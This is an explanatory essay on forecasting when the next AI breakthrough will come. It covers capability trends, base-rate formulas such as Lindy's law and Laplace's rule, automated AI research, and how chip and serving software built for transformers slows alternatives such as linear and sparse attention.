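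Public predictions are also a biased sample. Optimists are more likely to go into AI research, and bold predictions of early dates are more likely to be published. After allowing for these biases, AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* concludes that such forecasts are less reliable than many other kinds but still potentially fairly informative. Few of these forecasters had a long series of measurements to extrapolate from, as forecasters now do.

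### Trends that bend

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score at any time rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of about 90%. Someone who extended the earlier trend from that April would have correctly expected models to keep improving, but would have predicted a gain of 16 points over two years, almost half less than the 30 points implied by the later pace. At the old pace, a gain of 30 points would have taken until early 2028.

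The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. Epoch AI compared several possible curves, and two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit best on three of its four measures. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. The estimated break comes five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so other changes may have contributed, or the statistical estimate of the date may be imprecise.

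A smooth trend in top scores can also hide a new method, because it includes only the best model at each date. Suppose the old method scores 100 and gains 6 points a year, while a new one starts at 90 and gains 14. The new method catches up after 10 ÷ (14 − 6) = 1.25 years. Until then, the top score keeps rising by 6 points a year, and a forecaster who looks only at that score sees nothing unusual. After that, it rises by 14 points a year. Someone who plotted the two methods separately could have predicted the faster growth, but only after the new method had been tested a few times.

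A straight line can also come from several methods in succession, each slowing down as the next takes over. Anyone who extends such a line is assuming, knowingly or not, that another method will arrive in time. If none were coming, it would be hard to tell from the past scores.

The size of the acceleration depends on the scale. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the distance between two scores comes from the assumptions of a statistical model. A gain of 10 points at the top may therefore not represent the same improvement as 10 points lower down, which is a fair objection to the 90% figure. Epoch AI also advises caution about index scores from before 2023, which are uncertain and are used in estimating the earlier pace. But progress also sped up on a different kind of scale, by about 40% in October 2024. That scale, from the research organisation METR, measures the length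 of tasks models can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them.

Progress can also speed up without a new training method. According to Globaia, METR assessed how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research and estimated in November 2026 that progress at the company had about doubled in speed. METR warned that the public had to rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal. If the estimate is right, forecasters who see progress speed up again will have to determine whether a new idea or faster work on existing ideas caused it.

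### What experts think is missing

In March 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an audience of students that he would bet "there is another new architecture to find" that would be as large an improvement as the transformer was over the LSTM. He did not claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, depended on it. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, nonetheless treats the remark as an admission that present methods will not lead to AGI, as Marcus has argued for years. Dubach's more modest reading, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, is that the transformer is not the final design. Altman's bet is still bold, because the MIT group estimates that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM had reached about 350-fold at 2023 budgets.

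The news site Transformer quotes Ilya Sutskever as saying that AI is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Marcus lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as another doubter but does not quote him. Hassabis's position is milder than Marcus's: he has said in interviews that one or two more breakthroughs may be needed. A comment on Manifold summarises a similar view, that AI still lacks pieces such as better memory and continual learning (the ability to keep learning after training ends), but that today's large models will be a key part of the final system.

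Many academics are more sceptical. In a survey for a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The answers depend on how respondents interpreted "current approaches". Two people who expected the same developments could answer differently if only one of them counted reinforcement learning for reasoning as a current approach.

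Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, goes further than most by proposing a method. His Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) learns by predicting a compressed description of what it will see, rather than every pixel or word. In principle, this lets it ignore details that don't matter, such as the exact movement of leaves behind a car. A robot using one version moved unfamiliar objects on command. LeCun would combine such a model with a system that acts and learns from the results, so that the system could simulate actions before taking them. For now, this kind of planning works only on fairly short, specific tasks.

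Others expect present methods to be enough to reach AGI. Dario Amodei has argued for years that larger models and more training will probably get there, with ordinary improvements. Transformer notes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working, and that large language models might reach AGI before any of the alternatives are ready. The trend since 2024 gives this view some support. But a new way of training appears to have caused much of the recent acceleration, so the argument depends heavily on what counts as a new method.

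Apart from LeCun, most people who think something is missing describe what a new method should do but not how it would work. Many of them want AI that learns from less experience. A teenager can learn to drive in about 50 hours, while Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles and still make odd mistakes. The need is clear, and many researchers are working on it. If a system does learn to drive in 50 hours, nearly everyone who called for a breakthrough will be able to claim to have predicted it, however the system works.

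## Estimating when the next breakthrough will come from past frequency

Forecasters can use the frequency of past breakthroughs to estimate when the next one will come, even if they can't say what it will be. Insurers price storm damage in much the same way, without knowing where any particular storm will form. But insurers have records of thousands of storms, while AI has had perhaps half a dozen breakthroughs, and people disagree about which ones count.

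In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses the dates of past breakthroughs to estimate when the next one will come. He is answering people who say that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. His landmarks on the way to today's language models are neural networks (1950s), the multilayer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots (2022) and reasoning (2024). The dates are rough, but using the same list for each forecasting method makes the methods comparable. All calculations below start from 2026.

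### Three formulas

Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for things with no natural lifespan. For example, the longer a book has been in print, the longer it will probably stay in print. Suppose *T* years have passed since the last breakthrough, and today is equally likely to fall at any point in the wait for the next one. Then:

*chance of waiting more than t further years = T / (T + t)*

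The transformer is nine years old, and 9/(9 + 9) is one half, so the median wait for something as important is nine more years. The chance that it will take more than three years is 9/(9 + 3), or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that it will come sooner. For an advance as large as deep learning, which is 16 years old, the median wait is 16 years, and there is a 25% chance that it will come within a little over five. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs another advance of this size should give it a 25% chance of arriving in the next three to five years.

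The formula estimates when *some* advance as large as the transformer will arrive, but the sceptics think AGI needs a particular one. The chance of getting that one must be lower than 25%, because the next big idea might make video generation far cheaper and leave AGI as distant as before.

Another method assumes that breakthroughs arrive at random but at a constant average rate:

*chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−rate × years)*

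Alexander's list has three events in the 16 years after 2010, or 0.19 a year. That gives a 61% chance of another within five years. If only the transformer counts, the rate is one in 16 years and the chance falls to 27%.

The third method comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident one should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on *N* days so far. His answer was (N + 1)/(N + 2). This formula treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at the start that every possible chance is equally likely. After nine years without another breakthrough like the transformer, the chance that the tenth year will also bring none is 10/11. If it brings none, the chance for the year after is 11/12. The chance of five more years without a breakthrough is the product of five such fractions, 10/15, so the chance of a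 breakthrough within five years is 33%. This is Lindy's law with one year added to *T*.

The table shows the chance of a breakthrough within five years.

| What counts | Lindy's law | Constant rate | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything on the list since 2010 | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| Only advances as large as the transformer | 36% | 27% | 33% |
| Only advances as large as deep learning | 24% | 8% | 23% |

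Changing what counts as a breakthrough moves the answer by 40 to 53 points, while changing the formula moves it by 16 at most. The 8% is so low because it comes from one event in the 59 years since 1967, and few people worked on neural networks for much of that time. Dropping the chatbots of 2022, on the grounds that they were a breakthrough in product, leaves two events and lowers the constant-rate figure from 61% to 46%. Then counting next-token pretraining separately from the transformer raises it back to 61%.

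### Problems with the list

Alexander drew up his list knowing which ideas had succeeded. A similar list made in 2010 would probably have included layer-by-layer pretraining, which researchers soon stopped using. His list also leaves out backpropagation, which would have broken up the 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010.

Recent breakthroughs are especially hard to recognize. Someone listing breakthroughs in early 2018 might well have considered the transformer just a translation method and counted the time since the last breakthrough from AlexNet in 2012. The next breakthrough may likewise have already happened without anyone knowing it.

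The sample is also tiny. If breakthroughs do arrive at random, three events in 16 years give a standard 90% confidence interval of 23% to 91% for the chance of at least one breakthrough in five years. With one event in 16 years, the interval is 2% to 77%.

Lindy's law would have performed badly just before deep learning. In 2009, 42 years after the multilayer perceptron, it would have given a median wait of another 42 years and only a 2% chance of a breakthrough in the following year. This is not a fair test, since any such formula looks bad when applied just before an event. But the formula leaves out the signs visible at the time, such as faster graphics chips and larger collections of labelled images.

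Alexander himself doubts that the timing is random. His argument implies that the next paradigm will arrive roughly when it is needed. He argues that leading developers won't risk a new paradigm while more compute still improves language models. If more compute stops helping, he expects a few months of confusion while developers try the proposals they already have, and then progress at the old rate.

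The historical evidence for this is mixed. Neural translation replaced a method whose scores were still rising, and models without reasoning training have continued to improve since reasoning models appeared, so developers evidently adopt new methods before the old ones fail. An old method can also stall when no replacement is ready, as happened with hidden units in the 1960s.

### Starting from a better guess

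Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, adapted Laplace's rule to a related question, the chance that someone develops AGI by 2036. If every year from 1956 to 2020 counts as a failed attempt, Laplace's rule gives 20%. Davidson thought this far too high, because before any evidence the rule gives a new project a 50% chance of success in its first year and a 91% chance within ten. The results also depend on the arbitrary choice of trial length. With two-year trials, the chance of success in the first decade is 83%, and with one-month trials it is 99%.

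His solution was to replace the 50% with a first-trial probability based on other difficult projects. For example, he listed 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. Well-known mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. He settled on about 1 in 300 for AGI. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there have been *n* years of failure, then:

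*chance of no success in the next t years = (N − 1 + n) / (N − 1 + n + t)*

For AGI by 2036, this is 363/379, which leaves a 4% chance of success.

The same formula can estimate the chance of another advance like the transformer. Suppose a forecaster in 2017 had expected an even chance of one within 20 years, which makes *N* 21. After nine years without one, the chance for the next five years is 5/34, or 15%, less than half of Laplace's 33%. If the forecaster had instead expected an even chance within seven years, the gap between deep learning and the transformer on Alexander's list, the chance for the next five years would be 24%.

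A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the framework useless because no event clearly counts as a "first trial", so a first trial can't be given a sensible probability. Davidson accepts that the assumption of separate trials with a constant chance of success is unrealistic. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades these models gave yearly chances within a factor of two of his original estimates. The assumption therefore looks fairly harmless, but the first-trial probability is still a guess. Davidson calls his arguments for his value fairly weak and says others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

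### When effort grows

All of these calculations count a year in the 1970s the same as a year in the 2020s, although far more people now work on AI. Submissions to NeurIPS, for example, doubled roughly every four years between 2012 and 2023. If the amount of research doubles every four years, applying Lindy's law to research done instead of years passed cuts the median wait for another breakthrough like the transformer from nine years to 3.4 and raises the chance of one within five years from 36% to 64%. More generally, according to a comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, if the number of people observing a wait grows exponentially, a typical observer lives only about one doubling time before the wait ends.

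This estimate assumes that a year of research is as likely to produce a breakthrough now as it was in 2017. There are more researchers now, but if each advance needs more effort than the last, as in the other fields economists have studied, some of them only keep the pace from falling. Alexander thinks the growth in researchers and the rising difficulty usually cancel out, so the time between advances stays about the same. Because AI is attracting researchers unusually quickly, he treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work, if more people work in parallel and share what they learn.

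Davidson's approach lies between the two. In one version, he defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total research done so far. A field that grows at a steady percentage then gets the same number of trials every year, so growth makes success more likely only when it is unusually fast. He assumed that a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, compared with about 11% for AI papers, and this raised his estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. His final figure, which also gives some weight to growth in compute, is about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

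### Sudden jumps in other technologies

Other technologies offer a larger sample for a slightly different question. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps and measured each in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by two a year, and five years later a new machine reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in only five years, so it counts as a 95-year jump.

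*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found 88 jumps in 38 trends, each equal to at least ten years of earlier progress. Only 14 of these exceeded a hundred years and clearly broke with the earlier trend. Ten events produced all 14, including nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, an Egyptian pyramid and the *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it. The paper puts the average rate of such jumps at about 0.1% a year for each trend, or 0.5% over five years. These 14 jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress in the trends.

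These rates are probably too high for technology in general. According to *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts began with around ninety suggested changes that might have been sudden. It found at least one large, clear jump in 32% of the trends it chose. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposes that a third of those might pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would make the share 8%.

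A conceptual breakthrough does not have to cause a jump. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of its contest's trend, which covered just two years, so AI Impacts did not count it. AI Impacts did count the *Great Eastern*, although the ship's main novelty was its size. New ideas may more often change the pace of progress, as reasoning models seem to have done. Grace found a sharp change of pace in 15 of the 38 trends, usually at about the same time as a jump. The study is therefore better evidence about how often to expect a sudden leap in AI performance than about how often to expect a new idea.

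Seven of the nine clear jumps since 1900 had happened by 1960, although research has grown enormously since then. This gives some reason to doubt that more research makes jumps more frequent, but nine events in a hand-picked set of trends can't settle the question.

### Whether automated research changes the rate

AI systems now do some AI research themselves, which could make all of these estimates too low. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, measures how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models "lead" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Also in September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher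 a few days, while people still set the research priorities.

Both claims are mainly evidence about execution, meaning building, running and analysing experiments that someone has already decided to do. OpenAI's definition requires a well-defined task, so it leaves out most of the work of finding a new concept. Anthropic's index may include some conceptual work, but a rise in the share that Claude leads doesn't show that Claude has had any important new ideas.

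Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer to testing this. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and graphics chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the submissions then graded the agents' results as they would a conference paper.

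The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents had proposed directions very similar to the authors' own, but abandoned them after testing them on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all of the same failures.

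The agents scored 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, at least as high as their scores for quality, clarity or significance. They mainly lacked the judgement to tell whether an idea had really failed and what evidence would settle the question. Researchers need the same judgement to recognise a breakthrough, since a promising method often does badly at first. But the study covered only two papers, the graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and Kirgis and colleagues had yet to test newer models.

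In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model whether automated research can keep speeding itself up, with better AI making research more productive and that research producing better AI. They estimate that this process would sustain its own acceleration, without additional people or compute, if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough calculation, based on the gains AI engineers have reported since coding agents appeared, puts the actual figure at about 9%, and they say it has been rising. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how much faster algorithms would improve if models were more capable.

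Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making models run faster, and less with new network designs, which take far more resources to test. Progress could therefore speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the cost of that process to almost nothing, the total cost only halves. Further progress would have to come from improving the other process, which might require a new idea.

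In a simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, 2026), fully automating software research, along with 5% automation in other sectors, leads to explosive growth within six years. But full automation includes having new ideas, so the simulation assumes that AI can have them. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that progress will look closer to a straight line, because adding more agents and compute brings more waste and repetition. Repetition would be a particular problem in the search for new concepts, since a thousand copies of one model may propose many of the same ideas, while a thousand people with different training would probably try a wider range.

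Faster execution could still bring breakthroughs sooner, because some good ideas were not properly tested for years. Suppose that half of the time to a breakthrough is spent finding the right idea and half building and testing it, and that agents make the building and testing ten times faster. The total time falls to 55% of the original, so breakthroughs come about 1.8 times as often. Assuming a constant rate, the chance of another breakthrough like the transformer within five years would then rise from 27% to 43%. If finding the idea takes only a tenth of the original time, the chance would rise to 81%. Nobody has measured how much of the time is spent finding the idea, and the share may well differ between breakthroughs.

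## How chips and software built for one method slow another

A new method can need far less computation than the old one and still run more slowly. The chips developers use do some operations much faster than others, and engineers have spent years tuning the chips' software for transformers. Anyone who invents a different kind of layer has to rewrite much of that software, and until they do, the layer will look worse in tests than it is.

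### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) named this problem in *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Hooker argues that a breakthrough needs many things to go right at once, so the lack of one, such as a suitable chip, is enough to make a good idea fail.

The hardware lottery exists largely because chips fetch numbers from memory much more slowly than they compute with them. A chip that can do 10^15 operations and move 3 × 10^12 bytes a second must do about 330 operations per byte to run at full speed. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of two-byte numbers takes about 1,400 operations per byte, because the chip uses each number thousands of times. Adding the same tables takes only one operation for every six bytes, so the chip runs at about a two-thousandth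 of its full speed.

Transformers mostly multiply large tables of numbers, so chip makers add circuits for this, which makes transformers run even faster. A rival method might need only a tenth as many operations, but if it runs at 2% of the chip's peak speed while the transformer runs at 60%, it will take three times as long. Its compute-equivalent gain would not reflect this, because it is measured in operations rather than hours.

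Hooker's main example is the long neglect of deep networks. Ordinary processors handle complicated instructions well but are poor at multiplying large tables of numbers, which deep networks depend on. In 2012 researchers at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Engineers had developed graphics chips for video games and films, and it was an accident that the chips also suited neural networks. Software also favoured other methods. Until the mid-1990s most AI researchers used LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suit rules and logic but make neural networks cumbersome to build.

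Hooker admits that it is hard to prove the hardware lottery decided any particular case, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. Deep networks lacked labelled images and good starting weights as well as suitable chips. The transformer won partly for reasons other than its fit with graphics chips. The MIT group compared it with the LSTM by counting operations, so the large advantage they found does not depend on how fast either design runs.

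### Capsule networks

In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), Barham and Isard describe how this affects new research. Their example, which Hooker retells, is the capsule network, an image-recognition design that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published in 2017. A capsule is a group of units that outputs a list of numbers describing part of an image, such as the position and angle of a nose. It sends this list to the capsule for whichever larger object the description fits best, such as a face, and the network works out these matches over several rounds. Hinton hoped that this would help networks recognise objects from unfamiliar angles.

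Capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on graphics chips and Google's own AI chips. Barham and Isard attribute this to the kernels, the low-level programs that each carry out one operation on a particular chip. Engineers thoroughly tune a few large kernels for the operations that everyone uses. A researcher who needs an unusual operation can combine existing kernels, which wastes time moving data to memory and back between steps, or write a new kernel, which takes skills that few researchers have. Both options slow experiments, so fewer people try the idea and chip makers have little reason to support it.

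Better software could have reduced the penalty. *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions* (Nair and Jiang, 2018), a student project at Princeton, made training 2.2 times as fast by using a tool that generates kernels automatically. Capsule networks still never caught up with ordinary ones on large collections of photographs. Slow experiments may have held them back, or the idea may not have been good enough.

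### What a new kind of layer breaks

Linear attention shows how much a developer may have to rebuild. In full attention, the model stores a key and a value for every earlier token in a cache, which grows with the text. Linear attention replaces the cache with a single table of fixed size, the running summary. The blog of PyTorch, a software library that most researchers use to build networks, gives the simplest version of the update:

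*new summary = old summary + value × key*

The layer multiplies a value by a key to produce a table, which it adds to the summary. To look something up, it multiplies the summary by the current token's query. In theory, this takes less compute than full attention once a text is longer than a few thousand tokens, according to Haohai Sun, head of pretraining at the Chinese developer MiniMax, in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

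A new method needs training kernels first. A linear design's update does little arithmetic for each number it moves, so a simple kernel leaves most of the chip idle, and Sun says that memory speed limits many linear designs even in training. Sparse attention has a different problem: each token needs different parts of the earlier text, so the chip has to jump around in memory. Fireworks AI's *Optimizing MiniMax M3 Sparse Attention on NVIDIA Blackwell* says these scattered reads often cancel the theoretical speed-up.

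Engineers can recover much of the loss by changing the order of the work. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer in which each token reads only a few selected blocks of the text. The obvious program takes one token at a time and fetches its blocks, which gives about 16 operations per byte moved. The paper's program raises this to about 85 by fetching one block at a time and gathering all the tokens that need it.

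The next job is to split the work across chips. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and needs at least 16 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Each chip computes part of every layer, and the chips then exchange results. K3 also lets each layer draw on the outputs of much earlier layers, and under the usual arrangement every chip would repeat that step for every token. In *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source library for serving models, report that they divided the tokens among the chips instead. Nvidia's standard programs for exchanging data gave no speed-up with this arrangement, so the developers wrote their own.

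Large services often use one group of chips to read the prompt and another to write the answer. The first group has to send its stored data to the second. *Disaggregated Serving for Hybrid SSM Models in vLLM* (Lucchesi and Hu, 2026) points out that full attention and running summaries store different data in different sizes and layouts. A mistake in handling these differences could slow the model down or let data from one user's request get into another's. K3's software guards against such leaks by overwriting any unused space with zeros.

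Low-precision arithmetic, which saves memory and time by storing numbers with fewer digits, also works better for full attention than for a running summary. With full attention, the model writes each key and value once and never changes it, so a rounding error stays small. A running summary changes with every token, so the errors can build up. In a common 16-bit format, for example, the numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. If an entry in the summary is 1 and the next token adds 0.003, the result rounds back to 1. After a hundred such tokens the entry should be 1.3, but it is still 1. Storing the summary more precisely solves this but takes more memory.

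The serving software also needs a new way to manage memory. It normally allocates cache space in equal pages and assumes that every layer needs more pages as the text grows. Hybrids break this assumption because their layers hold different amounts of data, according to llm-d, a project for serving models across many machines. The software has to track both kinds of storage and keep them at the same point in the text.

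According to vLLM's developers (2026), the hardest part is reusing stored prompts, known as prefix caching. A chatbot receives the whole conversation again with every new message, and a coding agent may send the same files hundreds of times. With full attention, the server can keep the cache for the shared beginning and process only what is new. LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026) explains that those cache entries stay valid however the text continues.

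A running summary works only for the exact text that produced it. Suppose two users' prompts share their first 10,000 tokens, and the server saved the summary after the first user's 12,000th token. The second user can't use it, because it includes the first user's last 2,000 tokens and the server can't remove them. Pan, Wang and colleagues note in *Marconi* that the server would have to save many large summaries for each text, most of which would rarely be useful.

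In K3, the summary for one layer takes up about as much memory as a full-attention layer's cache for a few thousand tokens. If the figure is 3,000 tokens, and there are three summary layers for each full-attention layer, saving every summary after every token would take 9,000 times as much memory as the ordinary cache. Saving them once every 32,000 tokens would add only about 28% to the ordinary cache. The vLLM library can save summaries at intervals like this, and it always saves them at the end of a prompt, because the next message is likely to continue from there. It can also follow a rule from Marconi and save a summary when the same beginning appears a second time.

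The last technique to rebuild is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, discarding those it rejects. With full attention, the server deletes the cache entries for the rejected tokens. A running summary already includes those tokens, so the server must go back to an earlier copy or redo the calculation. Speculative decoding raised K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second. It worked best on code, where the model accepted about 4.7 tokens per step, compared with 2.6 in creative writing.

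These handicaps multiply. Suppose a new design needs a third of the transformer's operations, but its kernels are half as efficient and it can't yet use a form of speculative decoding that makes the transformer three times as fast. The new design will run at half the transformer's speed.

### MiniMax changes its mind twice

MiniMax has tried linear, full and sparse attention in turn. Its Text-01 model, released in January 2025, and its M1 reasoning model, released that June, combined a form of linear attention called Lightning Attention with some full-attention layers. M2, released in October 2025, used full attention in all 62 layers. So many people asked why MiniMax had gone back to full attention that Sun wrote a post to explain.

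Sun gives two reasons. The first is that the infrastructure was immature. Linear attention was sensitive to low precision, and prefix caching and speculative decoding did not yet work well with it, though he writes that all of these problems "seem solvable". The second is quality, which he calls non-negotiable. He says the main obstacle there was the difficulty of measuring it.

When MiniMax was developing Text-01, the hybrid matched full attention on the standard tests of the time and in small experiments. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at complex reasoning that combines several facts. The team devised tests for this weakness that needed less computing, and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention again. But they didn't know whether those tests would still predict real performance on an even larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses. Harder tasks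 also take far more computing to distinguish a real difference from chance. Sun finds this ironic, since the point of linear attention is to save computing.

The technical report *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) repeats both reasons and adds figures from a related experiment. The team converted some of M2's layers to sliding-window attention, in which each token can draw only on the text just before it, and continued training for hundreds of billions of tokens or more.

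| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding the commonest words in 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| Finding the commonest words in 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |
| Translating a rare language using reference material in the prompt | 60 | 45 |

Someone who ran only the first three tests would have concluded that sliding windows did no harm. The experiment does not show how much Lightning Attention lost, however, because a running summary contains something from the whole text. A model trained with sliding windows from the start might also have done better than the converted one. Sun's team found that the model had learned many of its ways of finding distant information early in training, and that later training could hardly change them.

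MiniMax launched M3, a model that uses sparse attention, on 1 June 2026. It has about 428 billion weights, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3*, and can process up to a million tokens. In each sparse layer, a small extra component quickly scores every earlier token and divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. The layer then applies ordinary attention to the 16 blocks with the highest scores, always including the current block. In these layers, each token therefore attends to at most 2,048 tokens, however long the text is.

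With the settings in the paper by Lai and colleagues, their cost formula reduces to:

*sparse cost / full cost = 1/32 + 4,096 / N*

*N* is the number of tokens in the text. Sparse attention needs a little over half as much calculation as full attention for about 8,000 tokens, a sixteenth as much for about 131,000, and about a twenty-eighth as much for a million. The saving can never exceed 32-fold, because the quick scores still cover every earlier token. The measured gains at a million tokens were smaller, 14.2× for reading a prompt and 7.6× for writing an answer, because selecting and gathering the blocks takes time.

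To test quality, Lai and colleagues trained three models with 109 billion weights on three trillion tokens. One used full attention throughout, one used sparse attention from almost the beginning, and one switched from full to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens. The three did about equally well on most tests. After extra training on long texts, the model that switched scored 72.1 on a set of tasks with 128,000 tokens, against 72.0 for full attention. On another long-text test it scored 45.9 against 46.5, and its largest loss was in finding and ranking relevant passages. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains in retrieval from long texts.

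This is much better evidence than MiniMax had for Text-01, because it compares matched models at a fairly large scale and includes long texts. But M3 is about four times larger than the test models, and most of the tests came before any reinforcement learning. The tests could still have missed losses like those in the earlier hybrid.

MiniMax reduced the infrastructure problem mainly by choosing sparse attention, which Lai and colleagues say they picked to reuse as much existing software as possible. M3 keeps a key and a value for every token, so the vLLM library can store them in its ordinary pages and discard rejected drafts as usual. vLLM's developers still had to write kernels for scoring and selecting blocks. They also had to adapt the kernels for writing answers to speculative decoding, because those kernels were built to handle one new token at a time. They listed a more compact, low-precision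 cache as future work.

Earlier work by others also helped. DeepSeek released a model with sparse attention in September 2025, and vLLM's developers (2025) had to work out how to manage the model's separate caches. When MiniMax published M3's weights on 12 June 2026, eleven days after M3's launch, AMD (2026) supported the model on its chips the same day. By September, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) listed further sparse designs from two other model families, LongCat and Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen.

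MiniMax found another way to handle long texts in M3 instead of returning to linear attention. M3 therefore provides little evidence about whether the problems with MiniMax's original hybrid could have been solved.

### Hybrids that other companies released

Other developers still used the kind of design that MiniMax had abandoned. Qwen released Qwen3-Next, a hybrid of linear and full attention, in September 2025, a month before M2. The vLLM library supported it, but vLLM's developers still listed prefix caching for hybrids as future work. Qwen and MiniMax had access to the same public software, so immature infrastructure can't fully explain why MiniMax abandoned the design. The lack of prefix caching may have mattered more to MiniMax, however, because it was building M2 for agents, which repeatedly send the same long texts.

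vLLM's support for hybrids improved quickly. In November 2025, PyTorch's *Hybrid Models as First-Class Citizens in vLLM* (2025) reported that hybrids were no longer experimental in the library, and named models from Qwen, Nvidia, IBM and MiniMax itself. By July 2026, the library offered prefix caching, speculative decoding and separate chips for reading and writing on the day Moonshot released K3's weights. K3 is Moonshot's largest model, and three-quarters of its layers use a running summary.

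Moonshot did much of the work itself. It wrote the first prefix-caching code for K3 and published a fast kernel for reading prompts. An outside programmer improved the kernel for one type of Nvidia chip, and vLLM's developers tested the improvements on another type within a day. Nvidia and AMD also contributed kernels. Moonshot announced the model well before it released the weights, as vLLM's developers had suggested, to give them time to finish.

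Later hybrids need less of this work. K3 initially reused a component that prepares data for layers like those in Qwen3-Next. The component worked but did many things K3 didn't need, and a version written for K3 cut the preparation time from 870 to 34 microseconds. The new prefix caching also works for other hybrids. LMCache's *Hybrid Attention Models*, a guide to a tool for storing and reusing caches, gives one procedure for K3, several generations of Qwen and other models. The first developer to use a new kind of layer therefore does most of the engineering, and its competitors benefit from it.

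These releases show that the software built around transformers can delay a new layer without stopping it. But linear attention is close to full attention, and its inventors designed it for the same graphics chips. K3 keeps full attention in a quarter of its layers, which suggests Moonshot shared some of MiniMax's worries about quality. Moonshot could also rely on help from Nvidia's engineers, whereas the inventor of a method as unusual as a capsule network probably could not.

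### Chips that run only transformers

Some companies are making chips more specialised. Etched, a start-up in California, announced a chip called Sohu in June 2024 and said it would run only transformers. The company claimed that this specialisation would let a server with eight Sohu chips produce more than 500,000 tokens a second from a model with 70 billion weights.

A chip like this could make it much harder for a new method to compete. Suppose running a transformer on it costs a fifth as much as on a graphics chip. A new method that halves the cost on graphics chips would look attractive today, but it would be two and a half times as expensive as a transformer on the special chip. Better software could not close the gap, because the special chip would lack the circuits the new method needs.

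Such a chip is also a risky investment. When Hooker wrote in 2020, a new chip typically took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and was worth building only if people would use it for more than three years. A company that began designing one in 2024 was therefore counting on transformers staying in use until about 2030. Attention has already changed a great deal since 2024. A chip with fixed circuits for full attention would not benefit from M3's block selection and might not run K3 at all.

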